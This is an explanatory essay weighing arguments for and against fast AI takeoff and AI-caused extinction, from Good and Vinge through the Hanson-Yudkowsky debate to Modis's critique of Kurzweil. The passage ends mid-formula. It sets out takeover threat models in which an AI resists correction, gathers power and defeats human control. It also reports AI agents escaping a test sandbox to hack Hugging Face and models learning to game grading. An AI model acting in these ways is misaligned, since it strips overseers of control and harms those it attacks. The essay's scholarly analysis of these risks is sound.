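# The Case Against Fast Takeoff and AI-Driven Extinction

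## What the skeptics deny: the claims about takeoff and extinction

Fast takeoff is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence (AI), after reaching roughly human ability, will go far beyond it in months or less. The usual proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems continue the research. Many people who expect a fast takeoff also expect AI that powerful to kill everyone. The idea of runaway self-improvement dates from the 1960s. Extinction became a public policy issue in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

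Economists, philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have disputed both ideas. A skeptic may doubt fast takeoff, AI-driven extinction, or both. A proponent thinks at least one is likely enough to plan for, but doesn't necessarily want it to happen.

### How fast: Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The argument for runaway AI progress comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose early version (Good, 1962) starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that engineers could build one to match a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton" for a little more money. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger, more economical one, after which science would develop explosively.

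Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) turned the idea into a short deduction. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

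"Intelligence explosion" now means any sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with no additional computer chips.

The first steps of Good's deduction are much better supported than the last. A machine that surpasses every human designer can, by definition, produce better designs than people can. But the definition doesn't determine how much better the designs are, how long the work takes, or whether the next improvement is easier or harder to find. The missing quantity is now called returns to research effort, which measures how much AI software improves for a given increase in research work. Progress that feeds on itself speeds up if this quantity is above 1, while each round takes longer than the one before if it is below 1.

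The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the outcome as the Singularity, a supposed point after which technological change driven by machine intelligence is too fast or too deep for people to follow or control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress at a faster pace. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, and wrote that without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also described how his forecast might fail. Engineers would be unable to automate the design work that better hardware requires, hardware improvement would level off, and nothing would ever "wake up". The result would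 be a golden age and also an end of progress.

Good gave no duration, and Vinge offered mostly images, such as "the blink of an eye". The philosopher Nick Bostrom specified timescales in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and takeoff is the transition to it from human-level AI. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom sorted takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely because he expected effort to rise while further improvement stayed equally hard or got easier, but he did not rule out a slow one.

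Other writers define takeoff speeds differently. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, takes a premise of "weeks or less" from a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of both fast takeoff and extinction. *AI Takeoff*, on the forum LessWrong, defines a "hard" takeoff as one lasting minutes to months. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, measures takeoff by economic growth instead. He expects a "slow takeoff", in which output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. At growth of 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be far faster than anything in living memory.

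Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* calls "slow" a misnomer and compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but steep. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the post discusses, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Someone who rejects takeoff in days may therefore still expect the whole transition to take only about four years. A denial of "fast takeoff" is unclear without a time limit, and "months or less" covers most of what proponents have in mind.

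Takeoff claims also depend on what is supposed to take off. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring how many years of progress in physical technology (batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft) at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' thinking. On a fast view, software improves rapidly for months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries of invention arrive in months, weeks or days. She suspects that many people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all by this measure.

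Bottlenecks and diffusion could slow change in the physical world. A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by people, firms and governments, which takes time even when the technology works. Proponents accept that bottlenecks exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, grants in *The Problem* that a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because traffic and time in the store remain. MIRI expects a superintelligence to find ways round most such delays. Much of the disagreement about speed is over how many it could avoid.

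### How it would end: the argument for extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers differ on which outcomes they count, so two people who both put the risk at 10 percent may be estimating different events. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, count near-extinction and a loss of all meaningful human choice as failures to survive, but not a world in which AI systems merely hold political control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, use "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction, because most of the public dispute is about extinction.

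The reasoning that leads from superintelligence to human death has roughly the same shape in MIRI's essay and in the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. AI progress will not stop near human level, and developers will build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence will pursue long-term goals persistently.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones its makers intended.
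4. Whatever the goals are, more resources and freedom from interference will usually serve them, so the system will resist correction and gather power.
5. It will be able to defeat human attempts to stop it. People lose control.
6. Its activities will then destroy what people need to live, or it will remove them as possible rivals. Everyone dies.

MIRI supports the first premise with examples from games and hardware. The program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of Go to playing far better than any human in three days, and transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. For the second premise, MIRI argues that a system useful enough to carry out a long project in a messy world must keep returning to its target when plans fail. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win even as it changes tactics at every obstacle. The argument doesn't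 assume that such a system has feelings or desires.

The third premise concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Developers of modern AI train a large network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. In MIRI's view, good behaviour under training is weak evidence about what the network will pursue once it is powerful enough to ignore its trainers. The fourth premise, known as instrumental convergence, has its own literature.

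MIRI illustrates the fifth claim with a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, and so do about two centuries of thinking each week. The argument for the sixth is that air, water, sunlight and food are useful for almost any purpose, and that a rapidly growing machine industry could produce enough waste and heat to make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent without an aggressive policy response.

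Reaching that figure requires high confidence in every premise at once. If each of the six premises had a probability of 90 percent, given the ones before, the conclusion would have a probability of about 53 percent; at 70 percent each, it would be about 12 percent. A skeptic about extinction therefore needs to cast serious doubt on only one premise. Proponents answer that this method favours whoever chooses the premises. Cappelen and colleagues instead reduce the argument to two premises (AI will become extremely powerful; if it does, it will destroy humanity) and list the ways people might survive. Science might hit a barrier, governments might ban the research, the powerful systems might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Only one of these has to happen for humanity to survive, but they argue that each faces serious difficulties.

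### Two claims, four positions

None of the six premises contains a date or a duration. MIRI gives self-improvement as one reason to expect superintelligence, but adds that AI tends to shoot past human ability in one field after another even without it. Cappelen and colleagues go further and argue that millions of AIs with merely human ability could be enough if they controlled weapons and much of the economy. Luuk's breakdown of a fast catastrophe into six conditions also separates speed from harm. Two of the conditions are that an AI gains knowledge quickly and that it quickly turns that knowledge into control. Another is that someone, or the AI itself, then misuses the resulting power, which Luuk allows may never happen.

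People hold all four combinations of these views. Good believed in the explosion and had high hopes for it. The website organism.earth, which collects his sayings, quotes him as saying that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Yudkowsky expects both the explosion and the deaths. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects neither. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) summarises a long podcast interview in which he argued that developers can manage catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures. He said that personal AI assistants would screen out manipulation by other AIs much as a spam filter does, and that breakthroughs would spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

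The remaining position gets the least attention. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the familiar "decisive" catastrophe, an open takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. This collapse would not require a takeoff, and it would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived.

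| | Ends well | Ends badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | I. J. Good, in 1965: an explosion that humanity needs, if the machine is docile | Eliezer Yudkowsky: superintelligence in weeks or less, then extinction |
| **Slow takeoff or none** | Yann LeCun: gradual development, with countermeasures at each stage | Atoosa Kasirzadeh: accumulating damage, then irreversible collapse |

In her Planned Obsolescence essay, however, Cotra thinks that disagreement about extinction is still mostly disagreement about speed. If a six-month lead in AI meant a lead of centuries in weapons technology, whoever or whatever held it could probably impose its will on everyone else, which would not be possible if the lead meant only slightly better software. The comparison that Koçak and colleagues draw between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable,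 supports her view, since the two differ largely over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

The two claims are logically independent, but people who believe one tend to believe the other because slow progress gives people time to notice a fault and repair it, which bears directly on the third and fifth premises. Evidence against fast takeoff should therefore lower anyone's estimate of the probability of a sudden AI takeover, but should do much less to lower their estimate of the slow erosion that Kasirzadeh describes.

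### Four kinds of denial

People on opposite sides of this debate do not always contradict each other. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, each pair from two different speakers. In 18 percent of the pairs, one person could have held both conclusions without contradiction. The figure depends on how the models classified the pairs and on which guests the podcast chose, but it fits a common pattern in which critics make one claim and get a reply to a different one.

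The boldest claim skeptics make is that superintelligence is impossible. Vinge mentions arguments by philosophers of his day that machines could never think. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a newer argument that "superintelligence" is incoherent because intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale. One coherent example is enough to answer a claim of impossibility, and Bostrom gave one, a mind that has ordinary human thoughts but runs a trillion times faster.

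That example doesn't answer someone who thinks the outcome is improbable. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. Thought experiments about what is conceivable don't change her estimate, so a proponent who wants to change it has to argue about probabilities.

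Some skeptics make a more modest claim, easily mistaken for a prediction, that nobody has shown that a fast takeoff or extinction will happen. The research group AI Impacts, in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, judges the standard argument for extinction "suggestive but not watertight". A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* finds Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff "insufficient" and adds that this does not make the conclusion false. Someone who takes this view might still favour precautions. Cappelen and colleagues would shift the burden of proof and have skeptics explain how humanity will survive. That is a fair demand of someone who predicts survival, but a strange one if the skeptic has only pointed out a gap in an argument. Governments, though, have to act on some estimate of the risk, and skeptics who say only that the case is unproven do not provide one.

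Other critics say that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that focusing on it may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does today. Their claim is about priorities and the effects of talking about extinction, so it could be right even if the danger were real. Swoboda and colleagues tested one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment and so draws attention from present harms. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the investment boom, which the success of ChatGPT explained more simply. This finding weakens the distraction argument but does not affect the probability of extinction.

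Mitchell made this complaint in the same interview in which she called extinction unlikely, and many critics likewise combine several denials. It helps to ask which premise each denial concerns and how strong it is. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts skeptics by where they stop accepting the standard argument, with labels such as "Fizzlers" and "Solvabilists". The same person may think the first premise nearly certain, the third unproven and the sixth improbable.

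### AI in December 2026

Many of the arguments on both sides are older than the AI systems they are now applied to. The leading models at the end of 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that public models succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Developers have had less success in controlling the models. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised what they had done only afterwards. In September,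 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, but called the risk from existing models low. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that "we are now in the singularity", though he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, a much less dramatic change than the one Vinge had in mind.

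## Robin Hanson against Eliezer Yudkowsky: would one project outrun the world?

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about the intelligence explosion on a blog called Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability. Hanson thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that the world economy might then double every month. But he objected to the idea that one team, or one machine, would pull far ahead of everybody else.

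*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of foom, which covers both speed and location. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, after which one AI would be far smarter than anything else around. A local takeoff happens inside a single project, while in a worldwide takeoff the whole economy speeds up together. Yudkowsky's *New report* of 2013 treats whether takeoff would be local or worldwide as a separate question. Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

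### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with a hypothetical company, UberTool. Firms that make tools also use tools, so a better tool of one kind can help improve another kind, which may in turn help improve the first. UberTool plans to improve a well-chosen set of tools this way in private, and to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

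The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

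Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing. Engelbart's mouse didn't redesign its users' brains, and one failed laboratory is weak evidence in any case. Still, the example led Hanson to ask more generally what makes the winner of a race finish far ahead. His list of factors included designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and early wins that bring in resources for the next round. Gaps shrink when rivals can copy each other, buy parts from each other and work to shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several more factors, including how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought that these two, together with the way self-improvement compounds, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

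### Growth modes

Hanson based his forecast of very fast growth on economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divided the human past into three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. He measured forager growth by population, which rose from about 10,000 protohumans to 4 million people over some two million years, nearly nine doublings. Farming and then industry each brought a sudden and lasting speedup. Hanson had worked out the pattern more formally a decade earlier in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998).

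| Growth mode | Doubling time, 2008 article | Doubling time, preferred model in the 1998 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 900 years | 909 years |
| Industry | about 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The right-hand column comes from fitting curves to estimates of world output. Hanson combined the output of the old mode and the new one as (*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*), where *x* is the old mode's output, *y* is the new mode's, and each grows exponentially. The closer *a* is to zero, the more gradually the new mode replaces the old one. He obtained 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. In this model industry is still arriving, so its underlying doubling time is 6.3 years, much shorter than the 15 years that economists observe. Each past transition, including the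 one from the growth of animal brains to foraging, had cut the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives the one or two weeks in the last row.

That forecast is less precise than it looks. Hanson also tried adding the exponentials together, which fitted the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7) but put the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The magazine's range also doesn't follow from its own numbers, since 15 years divided by its speedup factors of 60 and 250 gives three months and three weeks. Hanson's preferred model has also predicted poorly since. It has industry overtaking the older mode in 2020, when by its formula world output should have been growing at 5 to 6 percent a year and accelerating. Actual growth has been nearer 3 percent. During the debate, Hanson himself gave the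 pattern a quarter to a half chance of breaking.

Besides the curve, Hanson had an economic reason to expect AI to start the next growth mode. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace most workers would relieve the economy's main shortage. Factories could make such machines far faster than people can raise and educate children. Hanson guessed that the first ones would be emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains. Language models have since advanced much further than emulations, but his argument about growth doesn't depend on emulations coming first.

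Such a shift would be abrupt by most standards. In *Testing My Growth Model* Hanson forecast a change, within five years, to an economy that doubles every month or faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version in which the transition lasts about a decade. Hanson considered that plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal alignment problems, but he added that an even faster growth mode might follow within a year or two. That would leave much less time for testing.

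World output also doesn't show who would own the growth. Today, with output doubling every 15 years, an economy six months behind another on the same path is about 2 percent smaller. If output doubled every month, it would be 1/64 the size. Under Hanson's forecast, a small lead would be much more dangerous than it is now unless knowledge also spread faster, so his case against a local takeoff depends on copying and trade.

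### Content and leaks

Hanson thought that an AI's ability would depend mostly on what it knew and less on its architecture, the general design by which it learns and reasons. He took this view from Douglas Lenat. In the early 1980s Lenat had written EURISKO, a program that could revise some of its own rules of thumb. After its progress stalled, Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and he turned to Cyc, a huge database of common sense that his staff entered largely by hand. If Lenat was right, a brilliant new design would not be enough for a takeover, because its owners would still need the knowledge to go with it.

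The same view shaped how Hanson thinks about intelligence. According to AI Impacts, he sees it as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general, with most of the value in the specific ones. During the debate he granted Yudkowsky that some insights help with a vast range of problems, but guessed that such insights are rare and that most insights help with only a few problems. One team would find it difficult to monopolise progress made of many small advances, because they happen in different places.

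Information about advances also leaks to competitors. The gains from farming and industry were less concentrated among their pioneers than those from earlier breakthroughs, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to travel more easily. Competitors hire each other's staff, study each other's products and buy from the same suppliers. He expected AI developers to do the same, and AIs to trade with one another and with people. He thought war between humans and machines was possible, but unlikely if the machines were well integrated into the economy. He pointed out in the IEEE Spectrum article that nobody fears that short people will conspire to murder tall people.

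Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, thought Hanson's peaceful economy would give someone the means to overthrow it. In Hanson's scenario, owners would run millions of copies of a trained emulation and shut them down when a better one appeared. Shulman argued that workers who submitted to this would have to be extraordinarily obedient, and that anyone who could make them so obedient could use them to seize power. Hanson replied that many ordinary societies have accepted slavery and mass death without becoming totalitarian, and that owners could use milder methods, such as remote locks on the hardware. This reply makes a world dictatorship less certain, but gives no reason why a government with a six-month lead, the case Shulman asked about, wouldn't attempt one.

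### Why a new kind of mind might break the pattern

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and, by the figure he used, share 95 percent of their genes, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He inferred that a modest number of changes to a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it achieves, and that natural selection produced these changes without much more effort. He suspected a cascade in which better modelling of other animals' behaviour led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for intelligence.

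He also disputed what the growth curves measure. In every period Hanson had charted, brains of much the same design did the inventing. People improved their tools and methods, but nobody rewrote the brain. A self-improving AI could rewrite the thing that does the inventing, so each gain would add to the power available for finding the next one. Yudkowsky's example of such a loop was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When each splitting atom caused on average slightly less than one further split, the reaction died away. At 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. One more layer of uranium and graphite made the difference, and nothing about the previous layers would have warned an observer who merely extended the trend. He thought that a self-improving AI would likewise either stall or explode, and that a gentle climb between the two would take an unlikely coincidence. (Economists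 have since tried to estimate where AI software stands relative to that threshold.)

Hanson tested this theory against the past. If changes to the inventing process matter most, the greatest accelerations in history should coincide with them. Yet farming and industry sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans did, and Hanson judged that writing didn't cause the farming speedup and scientific thinking didn't cause the industrial one. Few early farmers could write, and what scribes wrote did little to improve crops. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had read too much into his scheme. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next speedup if such changes hadn't caused the past ones. The question was fair, but it can't be settled from history because history contains no case of a mind redesigning itself.

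In their sharpest exchange, Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees could not copy the human brain because genes don't pass between species, whereas human inventions spread by imitation. Yudkowsky replied that people would be in the chimpanzees' position, since they couldn't install an AI's improved reasoning in their own heads. Hanson asked why other AIs couldn't install it in themselves. Both were right, because copying between AIs would stop one AI from outrunning the rest but would do little for humans, who might end up facing many superhuman systems instead of one.

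### From AlphaGo Zero to a brain in a basement

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, and Yudkowsky took its success as evidence for his side. A single neural network had learned Go without using centuries of human knowledge of the game and played better as a result, and DeepMind had not needed other firms' specialised parts to build it. Hanson replied that computer science already had plenty of simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that no collection of them had come close to human-level intelligence.

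Language models have since supported part of each man's view. Models built on one general design now write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, much as Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture would suggest, and hand-built knowledge bases like Cyc have mattered very little. But the models acquired their breadth from an immense store of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. That content turned out to be easy to copy. Any laboratory with enough computers can train on most of it, so the need for content slows a newcomer much less than Hanson supposed.

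By then Paul Christiano had become the leading advocate of gradual takeoff. His 2018 definition of slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Hanson's forecast is a borderline case under this definition. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff. His central argument, based on incentives, was that if a powerful technique is possible, investors will usually have paid for a weaker version first. Yudkowsky rejected both the prediction and the use of output to measure takeoff. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died. If he is right, Christiano's test would detect a fast takeoff only after it had happened, because output would give no warning.

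Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the fullest recent defence of the 2008 picture. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, and expects it to come from an undiscovered learning method that resembles the brain's. He argues that the human cortex is a fairly uniform learning system whose design fits into a small genome, and that this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". Once somebody finds it, he expects a system of human ability to need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He thinks it might take 0 to 30 person-years of work to turn a program that looks irrelevant into a superintelligence.

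So little work would leave rivals almost no time to copy the new method, which makes Byrnes's takeoff local even if the AI never improves itself. He concedes to Christiano that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake, but offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also compares the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not found despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new method before people do, and says that it would hardly change his worry if they did, because he is worried about what happens afterwards.

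Hanson's old objection applies to Byrnes with some force. No single brain invented rockets. Eight billion people have the brain design Byrnes describes, and what any one of them can do depends heavily on what earlier generations wrote down and built. An AI could quickly read the written part, but it would still have to acquire the practical knowledge that nobody has recorded. Byrnes's figure of thirty person-years is, as he says, a guess about an unknown algorithm.

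### How the forecasts have fared

Developments up to the end of 2026 mostly favour Hanson. Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a midsize cluster of computers would be enough for high-grade thought if programmers knew how to use it. The leading companies instead spend on the scale of governments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. No company has pulled far ahead of its competitors, either. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models within about a week of each other that month, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked them first and second. Companies have released new versions every few months, each somewhat better than the last.

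Leaks have mattered too. Chinese developers trail the American leaders by months, and one way to keep up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This is the kind of copying Hanson had in mind. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

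But a rival can distil only a model it can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Rivals would then be unable to distil those models just when AI is doing a growing share of AI research. Even so, two companies would be ahead, not one, and staff who change jobs take ideas with them. Yet the public rankings no longer show how far ahead the leaders are, so a close race in them is weaker evidence against a local takeoff than it was a few years ago.

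Yudkowsky can also fairly say that his prediction hasn't been tested yet. He expected the leap once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and steady progress before that point is compatible with a leap after it. The years of gradual improvement are therefore weak evidence for or against such a leap. They are stronger evidence against the scenario of a small team with a secret insight and modest hardware, which Hanson set out to attack and Byrnes now applies to a different kind of AI.

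Christiano has become more alarmed. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reported his warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His forecast doesn't require one project to outrun the world. Several companies could train their systems in the same flawed way, release them gradually, and lose control of them together.

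## Theodore Modis against Ray Kurzweil: do growth curves level off?

Hanson got his doubling time of a few weeks by extending a curve fitted to economic history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity's best-known popular advocate, extended a much longer curve that starts at the Big Bang, and dated the Singularity to 2045. Many critics have called his view religious, but Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil had used, thought Kurzweil had fitted the wrong curve.

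### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) grants that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each method eventually exhausts its potential, so its progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again. But by then people have used the old method to develop a better one, and success has attracted more money and effort. A new S-curve takes over, so Kurzweil argues that the overall trend stays exponential or faster.

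Kurzweil's main example was computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The earliest used mechanical parts, and later ones used relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, and something else to continue the trend.

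He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century nearly 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil, who thought the doublings were speeding up, put the figure at about 20,000 years. This growth is enormous but always finite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside.

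### Modis's ceiling

Modis reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* for a forecasting journal. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Anything that grows under competition meets a limit, as rabbits do in a fenced field. The simplest equation for such growth is the logistic:

d*X*/d*t* = *αX*(1 − *X*/*M*)

Here *X* is the amount of growth so far, *M* is the ceiling, and *α* is the growth rate when nothing limits it. While *X* is small, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. *X* rises fastest when it reaches half of *M*, then slows and levels off.

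Kurzweil had already conceded that growth levels off for individual technologies. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that a succession of S-curves has a ceiling too, because the small curves together form a larger S-curve. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left to find.

Kurzweil agrees that even his overall trend must end eventually, so he and Modis disagree about how high the ceiling is. Kurzweil projects that the most powerful computers will perform about 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045 and eventually more than 10⁵⁰. Modis put the limit near 10²⁵. He derived it from the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. In his examples, which included world population and American oil production, the knee came at 3 to 28 percent of the ceiling, so growth from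 that point could be roughly thirtyfold at most.

This is a weak way to predict where growth will level off. Modis himself showed that an exponential has no real knee, because the apparent knee moves when the vertical axis is rescaled, so his method depends on when people happen to become impressed. In 2012 he used similar reasoning to predict that the number of transistors on a processor would rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion. By 2023 Apple was selling a laptop processor with 92 billion, about 30 times as many.

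### The milestones

A central chart in Kurzweil's book shows the time between major events in the history of life and technology, such as the first cells and the invention of writing. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a decade or two. To show that the trend didn't depend on his choice of events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources.

Modis had collected those lists and knew how poor some of them were. A biology professor had posted one online as a class assignment. Another had come without dates, which Modis filled in, and a third consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil counted his fifteenth source as further independent evidence, but it was an average that Modis had calculated from thirteen of the others.

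The lists may also share a bias. People remember more of the recent past, so any list of great events will tend to be crowded near the end. Modis raised this possibility after someone told him he should have included Facebook. If he is right, the bias undermines his own curve as much as Kurzweil's. It would make change appear to have accelerated in the past, which is all Kurzweil says his chart shows. He accepts that nobody can extend the chart into the future.

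Modis still used the data to forecast. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means more change. Using an exponential fitted to 28 milestones, he forecast the next three for 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change by about 2023. Using an S-curve, he forecast the next two for 2033 and 2078.

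By Modis's count, no milestone arrived in 2009, 2015 or 2018, which is good evidence against that exponential. His own curve has also needed revision. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his curve had predicted, with the next one due around 2050. He thinks societal complexity may now be at its peak. Yet the last three gaps between milestones on his new list are 46, 46 and 28 years. The most recent gap is the shortest of all, so the decline he expects appears only in the extrapolated part of his curve.

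### Two forecasts of infinity

The most famous failure of this kind of extrapolation concerns population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, going back almost two thousand years. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gave the number of people *N* in year *t* as:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

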